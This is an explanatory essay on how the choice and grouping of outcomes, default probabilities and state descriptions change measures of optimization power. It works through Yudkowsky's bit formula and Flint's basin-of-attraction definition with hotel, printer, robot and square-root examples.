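# How the choice of outcomes changes measurements of optimization power

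## What does a measurement of optimization power need before it can give a number?

Optimization power is a measure of how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes it prefers. The system can be a person, a chess program, a company, or a mindless process such as natural selection. The usual unit is the bit, which information theory uses to measure improbability. A result with a one in two chance counts as one bit, and a result with a chance of about one in a thousand counts as ten. The idea comes from theoretical work on artificial intelligence, where people wanted to discuss how powerful a system is without first settling how it works inside. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page by a group that studies the theory of agents, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space (the set of all conditions the world could be in), but notes that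 researchers disagree about what optimization is, both formally and intuitively.

### Yudkowsky's formula

The usual starting point is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in two blog posts. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky 2008) begins with a Toyota Corolla. The car contains something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a vehicle, let alone one as good as the Corolla. Its designers hit a very small target in a very large space of possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposes to measure the size of the target relative to the space.

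Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) sets out the ingredients. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst. The other is a measure, which gives each outcome a weight. To score a result, take every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved (the achieved outcome itself included), add up their weights, and divide by the total weight of all outcomes. Then take the logarithm to base two and reverse the sign:

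optimization power = −log₂ (weight of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ total weight)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, since the fractions can be tiny. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, all equally likely, with no ties in the ranking.

| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
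| Best | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2/8 | 2 |
| Third best | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Fourth best | 4/8 | 1 |
| Fifth best | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| Sixth best | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| Seventh best | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| Worst | 8/8 | 0 |

Each halving of the target adds one bit, so the step from second best to best is worth a whole bit, while the step from worst to seventh best is worth about a fifth of one. How much better one outcome is than another does not affect the number, because an ordering contains no distances. The measurement needs the weights as well as the ordering. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another page on Dovetail's site, explains that an ordering shows whether a system is moving up the ranking, but comparing how strongly two systems optimize typically takes more structure, such as a probability measure.

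The formula scores outcomes, and an action can have several possible outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that compares several formulas of this type, scores an action by averaging the bits of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the action. In the example above, an action that produces the best outcome half the time and the worst outcome half the time scores 1.5 bits. Doing nothing, which amounts to a fair draw among the eight outcomes, scores 1.09 bits, because the draw sometimes produces a good outcome and no outcome can score below zero. So a result worth one bit is very weak evidence that anything was steering the outcome.

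The preference ordering also has to come from something other than the result. Any exact string of heads and tails from thirty coin flips has a chance of about one in a billion. Anyone who sees the string, says the coin "wanted" it, and ranks it first must then credit the coin with 30 bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* raises this problem and answers that a supposed preference counts only if it makes events easier to predict. "The coin wanted this string" takes as long to write down as the string itself and doesn't help predict the next thirty flips.

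### Which differences count as different outcomes

In the example with eight outcomes, we assumed that those were the only possible outcomes and that they were equally likely. In a real case, someone has to decide which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is.

A bedroom at the end of the day could be described by the place of every object in it, or only as tidy or untidy. Each description gives a different outcome space, which is the set of ways the world could turn out as a given measurement lists them. If the room holds eleven objects and we record only whether each is in its place, there are 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, detailed arrangements.

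An outcome partition divides all the detailed outcomes into groups, called cells, so that every detailed outcome belongs to exactly one cell and each cell counts as one outcome. The most detailed partition of this room has 2,048 cells with one arrangement in each. A partition by the number of objects out of place has twelve cells, for zero up to eleven. "Tidy or untidy" has two cells, one containing the single tidy arrangement and the other containing the remaining 2,047. Coarse-graining replaces a partition with one that has fewer and larger cells, as in going from 2,048 cells to twelve or from twelve to two, and refining is the reverse. Physicists coarse-grain when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and leave out the position of each molecule. Brilliant, an online teaching site, also uses a messy room as an example, and notes that very few arrangements of the clothes amount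 to a clean one.

Choosing a partition means choosing which details to keep as well as how many. "Is the red jumper in the wardrobe?" also divides the 2,048 arrangements into two cells, of 1,024 each. It is neither coarser nor finer than "tidy or untidy", because it sorts the arrangements by a different feature.

### What would have happened anyway

Each cell in the list needs a weight. The simplest choice is the counting measure, which gives every listed outcome the same weight however likely it is. The alternative is the default distribution, which weights each outcome by the probability it would have if the system being measured were absent or inactive. Yudkowsky's posts contain both ideas. *Optimization* recommends counting when the outcomes are discrete. *Measuring Optimization Power* also allows counting, but interprets the result as how improbable the event would be without optimization.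 The two weightings agree when all outcomes are equally likely by default, but generally not otherwise.

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows how much the measurement can depend on the probabilities assigned to outcomes. Somebody builds a robot to tidy a room that can be in one of two states, tidy or untidy. The builder puts the chance that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1 in 2,048. (The room with eleven objects would give the same figure if each object were equally likely to be in or out of place, independently of the rest.) The room ends up tidy. Under the default distribution, that result counts as −log₂(1/2,048), or 11 bits. Counting the two states equally would have given 1 bit for the same result.

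The default distribution seems clearly better here. Another commenter on the post argues for it with a deliberately silly list of outcomes, in which the laws of physics either continue to hold or break in one of a huge number of ways. Anything that prefers the laws to hold is an extremely powerful optimizer if we count outcomes, but has almost no optimization power if we use default probability, because the laws were going to hold anyway.

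The robot example began as a reply to several commenters who disliked a measure that rests on somebody's probabilities. They argued that a person who understood the robot completely would not be surprised to see a tidy room, so the better one understands a system, the less it seems to optimize. That would be an odd property for a measure of what the system does. The reply is that the calculation does not use knowledge about the robot. The 11 bits depend on what would happen in the room without it, and a person who thought the room had only a 1 in 4,096 chance of becoming tidy on its own would credit the robot with 12 bits. Anyone uneasy about imagined worlds can instead set up the same mess twice, put the robot in only one of the two rooms, and compare the results.

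I think that answers the objection about surprise well, but the answer depends heavily on the words "without the robot".

If the owner would have tidied the room herself on half the evenings, the default chance of tidiness is one in two and the robot scores 1 bit for the same work. One sceptic in the thread compares getting a taco in Berkeley with getting one in a desert, and claims that finding the right default distribution is basically "the entire problem". That may overstate it, since the experiment with two rooms works well for a robot and a bedroom. It helps much less where nobody can run the same situation twice.

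### Impact and steering

Weather is the standard example of a world that nobody can run twice, and the butterfly effect is the standard example of influence without a purpose. The butterfly effect is the growth of a tiny difference in a chaotic system into a large one. The name goes back to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's talk *Predictability* (1972), whose subtitle asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In the textbook case, a gap of size δ₀ between two versions of the system grows exponentially, to roughly δ₀e<sup>λt</sup> after time t, where λ is a positive constant. Whether a real butterfly could set off a tornado is disputed. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that it could not, because friction between air molecules dominates at so small a scale. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects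 in Turbulence*, used a simplified model of turbulence and found the literal effect possible in theory, though the disturbance may first shrink until it is indistinguishable from random thermal motion. Here, the butterfly can stand for any small cause in a chaotic system.

Lorenz noted that if a butterfly's wing flap can help cause a tornado, it can equally well help prevent one. He proposed that, over the years, such tiny disturbances don't change how often tornadoes occur and can at most change the order of weather events.

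A system can have impact without steering. Impact is how much a system's presence changes the world, whether or not the change serves a goal. Steering, or targeted optimization, is influence chosen because of where it leads. If a butterfly's flap determines which town a storm strikes, the flap has an enormous impact, but it was not aimed at any town.

In an invented example, one storm a year strikes one of four districts, with equal chances, and one of the four is uninhabited. Butterflies' flaps may change which district the storm strikes in any given year, but over many years each district still gets a quarter of the storms. A machine, by contrast, diverts every storm to the uninhabited district because nobody lives there. Each success had a one-in-four chance of happening by default, so it counts as 2 bits of optimization. Ten successes in a row count as 20 bits if the storms are independent.

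In any single year, though, the flap might also happen to send the storm to the uninhabited district, and the formula would then give the same 2 bits, because it depends only on where the storm went, not why. A partition that is too fine or too coarse can make the problem worse. If the partition tracks the motion of every parcel of air, the flap eventually changes almost every detail, and an observer who assumes the butterfly preferred exactly the weather that followed will give it an enormous score, making the same mistake as with the coin. A partition that counts only the number of storms in a decade hides the flap's influence, but it also hides the machine's, because the machine moves storms without changing how many there are.

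This raises two questions. The first is how much the number of bits depends on the partition, including how it changes when someone splits an outcome into several or merges several into one. A similar question applies to accounts that define optimization by a basin of attraction (the set of starting states from which a system reaches a small target set), because they depend on how one describes states and measures the distance between them. The second question is whether a single partition can be coarse enough to leave out the flap and still fine enough to show the aim.

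## How does the number of bits change when outcomes are split or merged?

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2012 that measuring optimization power requires grouping outcomes. Describing every outcome in full doesn't avoid the choice of a partition, because a full description of the world includes the system itself. The robot that tidied the bedroom is still in the corner at the end of the evening, but the default distribution covers evenings without a robot, so it gives that exact scene a probability of zero. To score the result, someone has to decide which evenings without a robot are at least as good, which means treating a tidy room with a robot in it as equivalent to a tidy room without one.

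Suppose eight states are equally likely in worlds without a system, and the system brings about the second best. In worlds with the system, it prevents the other seven states. The measurement therefore pairs each world without the system with one that is "the same apart from the system", even though seven of those eight matching worlds could not exist. Armstrong concluded that some coarse-graining has to ignore the system's presence.

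He had met the problem before, in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), where he wanted to measure how much an AI changes the world. He imagined sending the AI's source code down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. One can then compare the worlds in which the code arrived with those in which it did not. Comparing them one by one fails because almost any fully described world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is near zero in one of the two cases. He therefore grouped similar worlds from both cases into categories and compared the probabilities of the categories.

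The random event does help with a related problem, where the default probabilities come from. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a research note on how theories of rational choice relate to optimization, points out that the distribution without an agent is easier to define when the agent's presence is only one possibility. In other cases, the observer has to deliberately ignore what they know about the agent. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a post that tests several formulas against a list of requirements, quotes an example of this from the essay *Meaning and Agency*. A friend is driving you to the airport, and the baseline has him turning at random at each junction. You actually expect him to reach the airport whichever way he turns, so to build this baseline you have to remove his competence from your beliefs and keep everything else. According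 to the essay, it is doubtful that anyone could write a general procedure for this without first having a way to detect agents.

One reply to Armstrong was to list the system's possible outputs instead of final states of the world. Outputs can be compared without matching worlds, but someone still has to decide how many outputs to list.

### Splitting an outcome

Suppose a town has eight hotels. A traveller ranks them without ties and ends up in the second best, which counts as 2 bits under the counting measure.

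Suppose the traveller stays in the same hotel, but the booking site now lists the nine rooms of the worst hotel separately. Two of the list's sixteen entries are then at least as good as the traveller's hotel, so the score rises to 3 bits. If the site instead lists the nine rooms of the best hotel separately, ten of the sixteen entries are at least as good, so the score falls to 0.68 bits.

Suppose a list has n entries, of which k are at least as good as the one achieved. Splitting one of the worse entries into m equally bad pieces changes the score to log₂((n + m − 1)/k), which grows without limit as m grows. If the worst hotel had 2,041 rooms, the traveller would score 10 bits. Splitting one of the k entries into m equally good pieces instead gives log₂((n + m − 1)/(k + m − 1)), which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

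Either split leaves the traveller's score at 2 bits under the default distribution. If a visitor with no plan has a one-in-eight chance of ending up in each hotel, each room in a nine-room hotel has a one-in-72 chance, and the nine rooms together still have a one-in-eight chance.

This is a further reason to prefer default probabilities, though they need a source. A person who has none may number the states by rank and use the ranks as amounts. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) calls this "an unjustified hack" and compares it to assigning equal probabilities to a set one knows nothing about. The comparison seems right, because equal weights, though they look neutral, imply a claim about the world that changes whenever someone edits the list of states.

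### Making the list longer

A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the score seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of the measure, later illustrated the objection by asking for the smallest prime between a million and a billion, and then for the smallest prime between a million and a trillion. Both questions have the same answer and take the same work to solve. If every whole number in the range counts as a possible answer and only the correct one as a success, the first answer scores about 29.9 bits and the second about 39.9.

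Armstrong accepted the point and gave his own example. A system has to print a whole number, zero or larger, and prefers smaller numbers, so it prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, there are 10<sup>10</sup> possible results and the score is 33.2 bits. If it can handle twenty, the score is 66.4 bits, although printing 0 is just as easy.

Lengthening the list of outcomes can change the score by an absurd amount even when it makes little practical difference. One example in the same dispute was the search for the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. Searching all programs below ten gigabytes instead of all programs below one gigabyte probably makes no difference, but it adds about 72 billion bits when the score is calculated by counting programs.

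Using default probabilities doesn't always fix this. Splitting a hotel into rooms divides an existing probability, but letting a printer print more digits adds results that were previously impossible. These new results change the score only to the extent that the printer would produce them by default. If the printer would otherwise produce every number it can hold with equal probability, the default distribution gives the same 33.2 and 66.4 bits as counting the outcomes. If it would otherwise print one random digit, 0 has a one in ten chance and scores 3.3 bits on both printers.

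An infinite list of outcomes can make the number of bits infinite or zero. If the printer had no limit and every number counted equally, a system that preferred small numbers would get infinitely many bits for printing 0. A system that preferred large numbers would get zero bits for any number it printed, since only finitely many numbers are worse and infinitely many are better. Armstrong also got an infinite score when he tried to score uncertain results by treating every possible lottery over the eight outcomes as an outcome. If weight is spread evenly over this continuum of lotteries, the certainty of the best outcome is a single point with no weight, so its score jumps from 3 bits to infinity. One commenter replied that real systems never achieve complete certainty. That is true, but a lottery close enough to certainty can still have arbitrarily many bits.

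How serious this problem is depends on what the score is for. In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Armstrong asked whether a fully defined measure existed. The main complaint in the comments was that a score on one problem is little evidence of general ability. A program that tries every possibility gets full marks if it runs long enough. Armstrong answered that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time available, and that a slow search that somebody shuts down after a year without results has achieved nothing. In his view, a foolish king should get more bits than a brilliant peasant, because the score measures a system's power in practice.

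That answer addresses the complaint about exhaustive search, but it works less well against another example from the same thread, which compares ordinary subtraction with finding values that make a long logical formula true. No known method solves the second problem efficiently in general. Yet one can choose a case of each in which a random guess has the same chance of being right, say one in a million, so that solving either is worth about 20 bits. Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on his post that effort is a different quantity, and that he was measuring the weight of a region, not how much work a particular method needs to reach it. His position is consistent, but it gives up the everyday meaning of "power", which matters to anyone who wants to know how capable a problem solver is.

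### Merging outcomes

Merging puts several outcomes into one cell. If every outcome keeps its default probability and a cell's probability is the sum of its members' probabilities, whether the score changes depends on which outcomes share a cell.

Merging equally good outcomes into one cell doesn't change the number of bits. Suppose somebody flips three coins and wants as many heads as possible. Of the eight strings of heads and tails, the three with exactly two heads are equally good, as are the three with exactly one. Two heads score 1 bit whether one uses the eight strings or four cells for zero, one, two and three heads, because the formula already adds up the probability of everything at least as good as the result, including ties. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* builds its cells this way, grouping configurations only by the value they reach on whatever the process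 is minimizing.

When two outcomes are nearly tied, a small change in preference can change the number of bits abruptly. Suppose the traveller gradually warms to the third-best hotel. Her own stay is worth 2 bits until she likes the two hotels equally, when its value drops to 1.42 bits because three hotels are now at least as good as hers. *Optimisation Measures* lists this jump as a failure of continuity. Rounding off small differences in preference is therefore also a kind of merging.

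A second type of cell covers consecutive outcomes in the ranking. If a guidebook calls the four best hotels "good" and lists the other four by name, the traveller in the second-best hotel counts as having reached a good hotel. The good hotels have half of the default probability, so her score falls from 2 bits to 1.

This kind of merging can never raise the score. Before the merger, the formula adds up the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Afterwards, it adds up those at least as good as the worst member of the achieved cell, which includes all the earlier ones and possibly more. If the share is U before and V after, the score falls by log₂(V/U). Here U is 2/8 and V is 4/8, so the score falls by 1 bit. Results outside the merged cell keep their scores. For the same reason, splitting a cell into pieces of different quality can raise the score, even under the default distribution.

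The third type of cell mixes good and bad outcomes. Suppose the best and the worst hotel both stand on the harbour, and the record gives only "harbour" as the location. The cell needs a place in the ranking, but an ordering of hotels does not determine it. One natural rule comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, which *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* uses. Under this rule, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the hotels are worth 1 to 8 points, the harbour averages 4.5 and ranks just below the fourth-best hotel.

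| Hotel achieved | No merging | Four best merged | Best and worst merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 3 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Second best | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Third best | 1.42 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth best | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Fifth best | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Sixth best | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Seventh best | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |

A guest in the worst hotel goes from 0 bits to 0.68, while a guest in the best hotel loses more than three quarters of their score. The merger also changes every other guest's score. The second-best hotel now ranks first and scores 3 bits, although neither the hotel nor the chance of reaching it has changed.

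The scores in the last column also depend on how many points each hotel is worth, not only on the order of the hotels. If the worst hotel were worth −100, the harbour would average −46 and rank last, so guests in both of its hotels would score zero.

### The score of doing nothing

Doing nothing scores an average of 1.09 bits with eight equally likely outcomes, and this average also depends on the partition. With two equally likely cells, it is 0.5 bits, because the score is equally likely to be 1 bit or 0. With n equally likely cells and no ties, it is the average of log₂(n/k) for k from 1 to n.

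| Equally likely cells | Expected score without an optimizer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 1.09 |
| 16 | 1.23 |
| No limit | 1.44 |

The last figure is log₂ e, where e is about 2.718. It is also the upper limit for unequal cells, provided the scorer fixes the cells and their ranking in advance and uses the correct default probabilities. For every partition, including one with mixed cells, the chance that an unassisted result lands in the best fraction t of the distribution is at most t, so the chance of scoring b bits or more by luck is at most one in 2<sup>b</sup>. A system that averages 5 bits over many independent trials is therefore getting results the default would not, even if another partition would have given 3 or 8 bits.

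This resembles the p-value in statistics, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* raised the resemblance as a criticism. If the only optimizers that could be present always achieve at least 100 bits, a result worth 10 bits is evidence that none was at work, even though that result would be unlikely by chance.

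Many people would want a measure to give zero when nothing has improved. *Optimisation Measures* formally requires the score to be zero whenever expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is the same as by default. A measure proposed by Scott Garrabrant meets this requirement, but Yudkowsky's score does not, because it is zero only when the worst outcome is certain. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) avoids the difficulty by defining an optimizer as a rule that takes a goal, a starting distribution and an amount of optimizing power, and returns a new distribution. With zero power, the rule returns the starting distribution unchanged. But the power is an input to the theory, so the definition doesn't provide a way to measure it from a result.

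Even for quite different measures, it can be hard to keep the score for having no influence the same when the number of groups of outcomes changes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures in bits how much power a person has over which of k groups of outcomes occurs. For a single choice, the score is at most log₂ k, which it reaches if the person can bring about whichever group they choose with certainty. If every group has a chance of 1/k whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, where ζ sets how much reliability matters. The paper argues for setting ζ to 2, which gives a person with no influence −1 bit with two groups and −3 bits with eight.

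### Weighting outcomes by their value

*Optimisation Measures* discusses a variant of Yudkowsky's formula that takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. For each outcome, take its value above the worst outcome on the list and multiply by its default probability. Then replace the share of probability in the original formula with the share of this weighted value:

score = −log₂ (weighted value of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved ÷ weighted value of all outcomes)

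With hotels worth 1 to 8 points, the second best scores −log₂(13/28), or 1.11 bits. The score depends on the worst outcome, which is a problem because adding a terrible hotel that has no chance of being chosen changes every score. *Optimisation Measures* claims that a bad enough addition can push the score arbitrarily close to zero, because almost all the expected value then comes from avoiding a hotel that was never going to be chosen.

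The objection to the variant is sound, but it gets the direction of the change wrong. Adding an impossible hotel worth −1,000 points raises the score of the second-best hotel from 1.11 bits to just under 2. Avoiding the disaster adds nearly the same amount to each of the eight real hotels, so the value differences between them matter less and the formula approaches Yudkowsky's original score. It approaches zero only where the original score was zero.

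Adding an extremely good outcome makes the weighted score collapse. Suppose the town gains a ninth hotel worth a billion points, with a default chance of one in a million. That hotel now accounts for nearly all the expected value. Because it is better than the traveller's hotel, which was the second best of the original eight, the traveller's score falls to about 0.003 bits. The unweighted score would stay at about 2. One commenter proposed measuring value from the default instead of the worst outcome, but if the reference point is the default expected value, the gains and losses cancel and the formula divides by zero.

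### Which comparisons survive

Suppose two travellers rank the same eight hotels identically, and one ends up in a better hotel than the other. Splitting outcomes into equally good pieces never reverses the travellers' order. Merging hotels that are next to each other in the ranking never reverses it either, though it can produce a tie. Merging hotels that are not next to each other can reverse the order, as the harbour hotels show.

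The gap between two results' scores depends less on the list of outcomes than the scores themselves do. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, so the total weight of the list cancels out. Printing 0 scores 3.3 bits more than printing 9 on both the ten-digit and the twenty-digit printer. Even under the counting measure, then, adding outcomes worse than both results can't widen the gap. Splitting the better outcomes still changes it. Listing the best hotel's nine rooms separately shrinks the gap between the best and second-best hotels from 1 bit to 0.15.

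When an action's result is uncertain, merging outcomes can reverse its order relative to another action, even if the merger could never reverse the order of two definite results. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One action guarantees the middle outcome, while the other gives the worst or the best with equal chance. The first has the higher expected value, 3 against 2, but scores only 0.58 bits against 0.79. Merging the two better outcomes into a single cell leaves the first action at 0.58 bits but lowers the gamble to 0.29, so the first action now scores higher.

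Comparisons between systems with different goals depend even more on how outcomes are listed. If two travellers rank eight hotels in exactly opposite orders and each gets their second choice, both score 2 bits. If the hotel that the first traveller likes least and the second likes most is then listed as nine separate rooms, the counting measure gives the first traveller 3 bits and the second 0.68. Using default probabilities keeps both at 2 bits, so the comparison needs a default distribution that both sides accept, as well as a decision about who should choose the cells.

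The score also depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely states, only one of which is solved. A machine that always solves it scores 3 bits for one puzzle and 6 bits for two, since the chance of solving both by luck is 1 in 64. The machine is no stronger in the second case. Dividing by the number of puzzles gives 3 bits again, provided that everyone agrees on what counts as one puzzle. Yudkowsky noted a similar ambiguity about IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because its programmers optimized once, while the machine had to find its moves again in every game.

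## Why do basin-of-attraction accounts depend on how states are described?

Counting bits means measuring how unlikely a result was. Another approach is to watch how a system changes over time and check whether it ends up in the same place from many starting points. The best-known version is in *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint. His definition needs no ranking of outcomes and no default distribution, but it still has a problem like the one with partitions. It needs a list of the system's possible states, and whether the system counts as optimizing can change with the list.

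### A program that recovers from interference

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two by searching for the number x that minimizes (x² − 2)². It starts with a guess, calculates the slope there, takes a step downhill, and repeats. If the first guess is 1 and each step is 0.05 times the slope, the guesses run 1, 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 and so on towards 1.414.

Suppose somebody pauses the program and overwrites the current guess with 2. The next guess is 1.2, and the program continues as before. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer if somebody changed a central variable halfway through.

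Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of states, the target set, from any state in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite perturbations. The program's target set contains one state, in which the guess is as close to √2 as the computer can store. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can represent, but that set is too large. With the step size above, any first guess between 0 and 2.6 leads to √2, but 3 leads to −√2, and 4 makes the numbers grow without limit.

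Yudkowsky's measure compares a result with what would have happened without the system, whereas Flint looks at the whole system without separating the part that optimizes from the part it acts on. He imagines a sealed building site containing both the builders and the bricks. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A tree has no separate part that does the optimizing, but it still grows to full size after somebody cuts off a branch.

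Flint's definition also has no counterpart to the second-best outcome, because a state is either in the target set or outside it. Robustness does come in degrees, meaning how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb and how large they can be. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom if somebody moves it. Adding a robot that brings the ball to the bottom lets the system also cope with a barrier across the slope.

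A critical review under the essay calls the clause about perturbations redundant. The basin already contains every state from which the system heads for the target, so a disturbance that leaves the system inside the basin can't stop it. Without that clause, the definition is close to what mathematicians call an attractor. The reviewer is right if every disturbance is a change from one listed state to another. But if the list contains only the possible values of the guess, it leaves out damage to the program's code, and the basin doesn't determine whether the system would still reach the target after such damage.

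### Comparing the sizes of the two sets

Daniel Filan pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a small region. Flint's definition avoids this by requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin. Flint takes both sets to be the states in which all the water is inside the bottle, so they are equal and the capped bottle is not an optimizing system.

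One reader answered that the basin could instead be chosen to include states with water outside the bottle. The question would then be whether that water gets in. An ordinary cap keeps it out, but an imaginary cap that only lets molecules in would eventually admit it. Flint's choice of basin excludes both bottles, although the second collects water from the room.

One fix is to define the basin as the set of all states from which the system reaches the target. The observer then no longer chooses the basin, but still chooses the states and the target.

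Suppose a system has eight states and always ends up in the same one. If all states have equal weight, the basin is eight times as large as the target, and the score, which is the base-two logarithm of that ratio, is 3 bits. Now add 100 binary variables that have no effect on anything else, and let the system reset them all to 0 at every step. There are now 8 × 2<sup>100</sup> states and still only one target state, so the score rises to 103 bits.

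The reader who raised this objection also gave a less artificial case, a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. Its score grows with the memory set aside for the variable, just as the score for printing 0 grew with the number of digits the printer could handle. The reader suggested choosing the simplest adequate description, but doubted that this would make observers agree. The model for such agreement is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The choice of programming language changes that length only by a limited amount, whatever the string. There is no such limit on how much dummy variables can change the score, because an observer can always add more.

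Default probabilities stopped the score from changing when a booking site split hotels into rooms. They are harder to use here because Flint's definition treats the system as a whole, with no separate optimizer to remove. But we can still assign probabilities to the starting states. If the dummy variables almost certainly start at 0, they add almost nothing to the score. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* recommends measuring both the basin and the target set by probability, on the grounds that moving from a less probable region to a more probable one isn't optimization, even if the second region contains fewer states.

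The same post points out that "smaller" is unclear for infinite sets. Dividing by 100 pairs every number between 0 and 1 with exactly one number between 0 and 0.01, so the two intervals are equally large by the usual way of counting infinite sets. Most people would call the second interval smaller because it is shorter, but measuring size by length is an additional assumption, and other measures are possible.

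Whether a system has a basin at all can depend on which variables the description includes. One critic of Flint's definition described a program that finds a minimum in a single step, by algebra. It seems to optimize, but it makes no succession of guesses and has nothing that looks like a starting point, so the definition excludes it if the description omits the memory that will hold the answer. A defender of the definition proposed including that memory, which can contain anything before the program runs and contains the solution afterwards. The critic objected that every deterministic program with an output would then be an optimizer, and the defender more or less agreed.

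### What "towards" means

If a system has to reach its target set, we only need to know which states are in the set to tell whether it has succeeded. But a system can also approach a target without ever reaching it. In exact arithmetic, the guesses in the example keep getting closer to √2 but never equal it. We can't describe them as getting closer without a state metric, which is a rule for measuring the distance between two states.

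Suppose a machine solves a Rubik's cube in the fewest possible turns. The cube gets closer to the solved state with every turn if distance means the number of turns left, but it may move further away several times before it is solved if distance means the number of stickers on the wrong face. We can make any system that eventually reaches its target seem to approach it steadily by defining distance as the number of steps left.

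Another reader of the essay asked why anyone who ranks all the states by distance would still divide them into target and non-target states. The reader preferred to describe an optimizing system as one that increases some quantity despite perturbations, and gave the example of somebody who wants to travel as fast as possible, for whom no speed counts as reaching the target. Flint had noticed a similar difficulty with a person who works to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit. Describing such cases in terms of a quantity to increase seems more natural, but it brings back much of the ranking that Yudkowsky's measure requires.

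### Halving a number

Suppose a system's only variable is a number x between 0 and 1, and the system halves it at every step. The target set contains the values below 0.01. The system reaches this set within seven steps from any starting point and then stays there.

If weight is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, the target, x below 0.01, has one hundredth of the total, and reaching it is worth log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If x instead starts between one millionth and 1, with equal weight on each factor of ten, the target covers four of the six factors of ten. It then has two thirds of the weight, and reaching it is worth 0.58 bits, although the rule and the target haven't changed. An even spread over x could suit the position of a bead on a wire, while equal weight on each factor of ten could suit a concentration, which chemists often put on a logarithmic scale.

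The distances between states also depend on the scale. Measured in x, the states 0.8 and 0.4 start 0.4 apart and are 0.2 apart after one step. On a scale of log₂ x, they start one unit apart and stay one unit apart, because every halving moves both of them down by one unit. All the states move in the same direction at the same speed on this scale, so they never converge. The point 0, which they all approach when distance is measured in x, is not on the logarithmic scale.

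Other changes of coordinates keep 0 in place but still change the numbers.

| Coordinate | Effect of one step | Target set | Bits under an even weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | Multiplies by 0.5 | Below 0.01 | 6.64 |
| √x | Multiplies by 0.71 | Below 0.1 | 3.32 |
| x² | Multiplies by 0.25 | Below 0.0001 | 13.29 |
| log₁₀ x, from −6 to 0 | Subtracts 0.30 | Below −2 | 0.58 |

Convergence is preserved under the first two changes, from x to √x and from x to x². In general, a continuous change of coordinates preserves convergence if it has a continuous inverse and is defined at the limit point. The rate of convergence can change, as the table shows. But if the change of coordinates and its inverse are both smooth at the limit point, the distance to that point still eventually shrinks by about half at each step. Neither √x nor x² meets this condition at 0.

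Relative sizes, however, can change under a smooth change of coordinates. For example, the coordinate 1.01x/(x + 0.01) is smooth, has a smooth inverse, and runs from 0 to 1 as x does. In this coordinate the target is everything below 0.505, so under a uniform weighting, reaching it counts as only 0.99 bits.

Whether a system converges depends partly on how the distance between states is measured. If any two different states count as one unit apart, a system that moves through 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on never gets closer to 0, because each of these states is one unit away from it. This metric is of little use for a moving number, but it is natural for a list of unrelated options.

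### What the target mentions

Flint says a billiard table isn't an optimizing system, because moving one ball while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest. Cutting a branch off a young tree also changes its final shape, but he counts the tree as an optimizing system because its target set includes every shape that a full-grown tree could have. If the billiard table's target set is likewise every state in which all the balls are at rest, the table also seems to meet the definition, since the balls still come to rest after one is moved. This target set is also small, because at least one ball is moving in nearly all combinations of positions and speeds.

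A reader made a similar point about a satellite. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimizing system because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. But drag from thin air slows a satellite in a low orbit, so it tends to end up as scrap on the ground. If the target is the orbit, drag is a disturbance and a rocket that corrects the orbit is part of the optimizing system, but if the target is the scrap, the rocket is the disturbance and drag is part of the system.

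Another comment described a metal bar that is hotter at one end. The bar's temperature evens out from a huge range of starting temperatures, and does so again if somebody warms one spot. The bar seems to have a target set, a large basin and good robustness, but most people wouldn't call it an optimizer.

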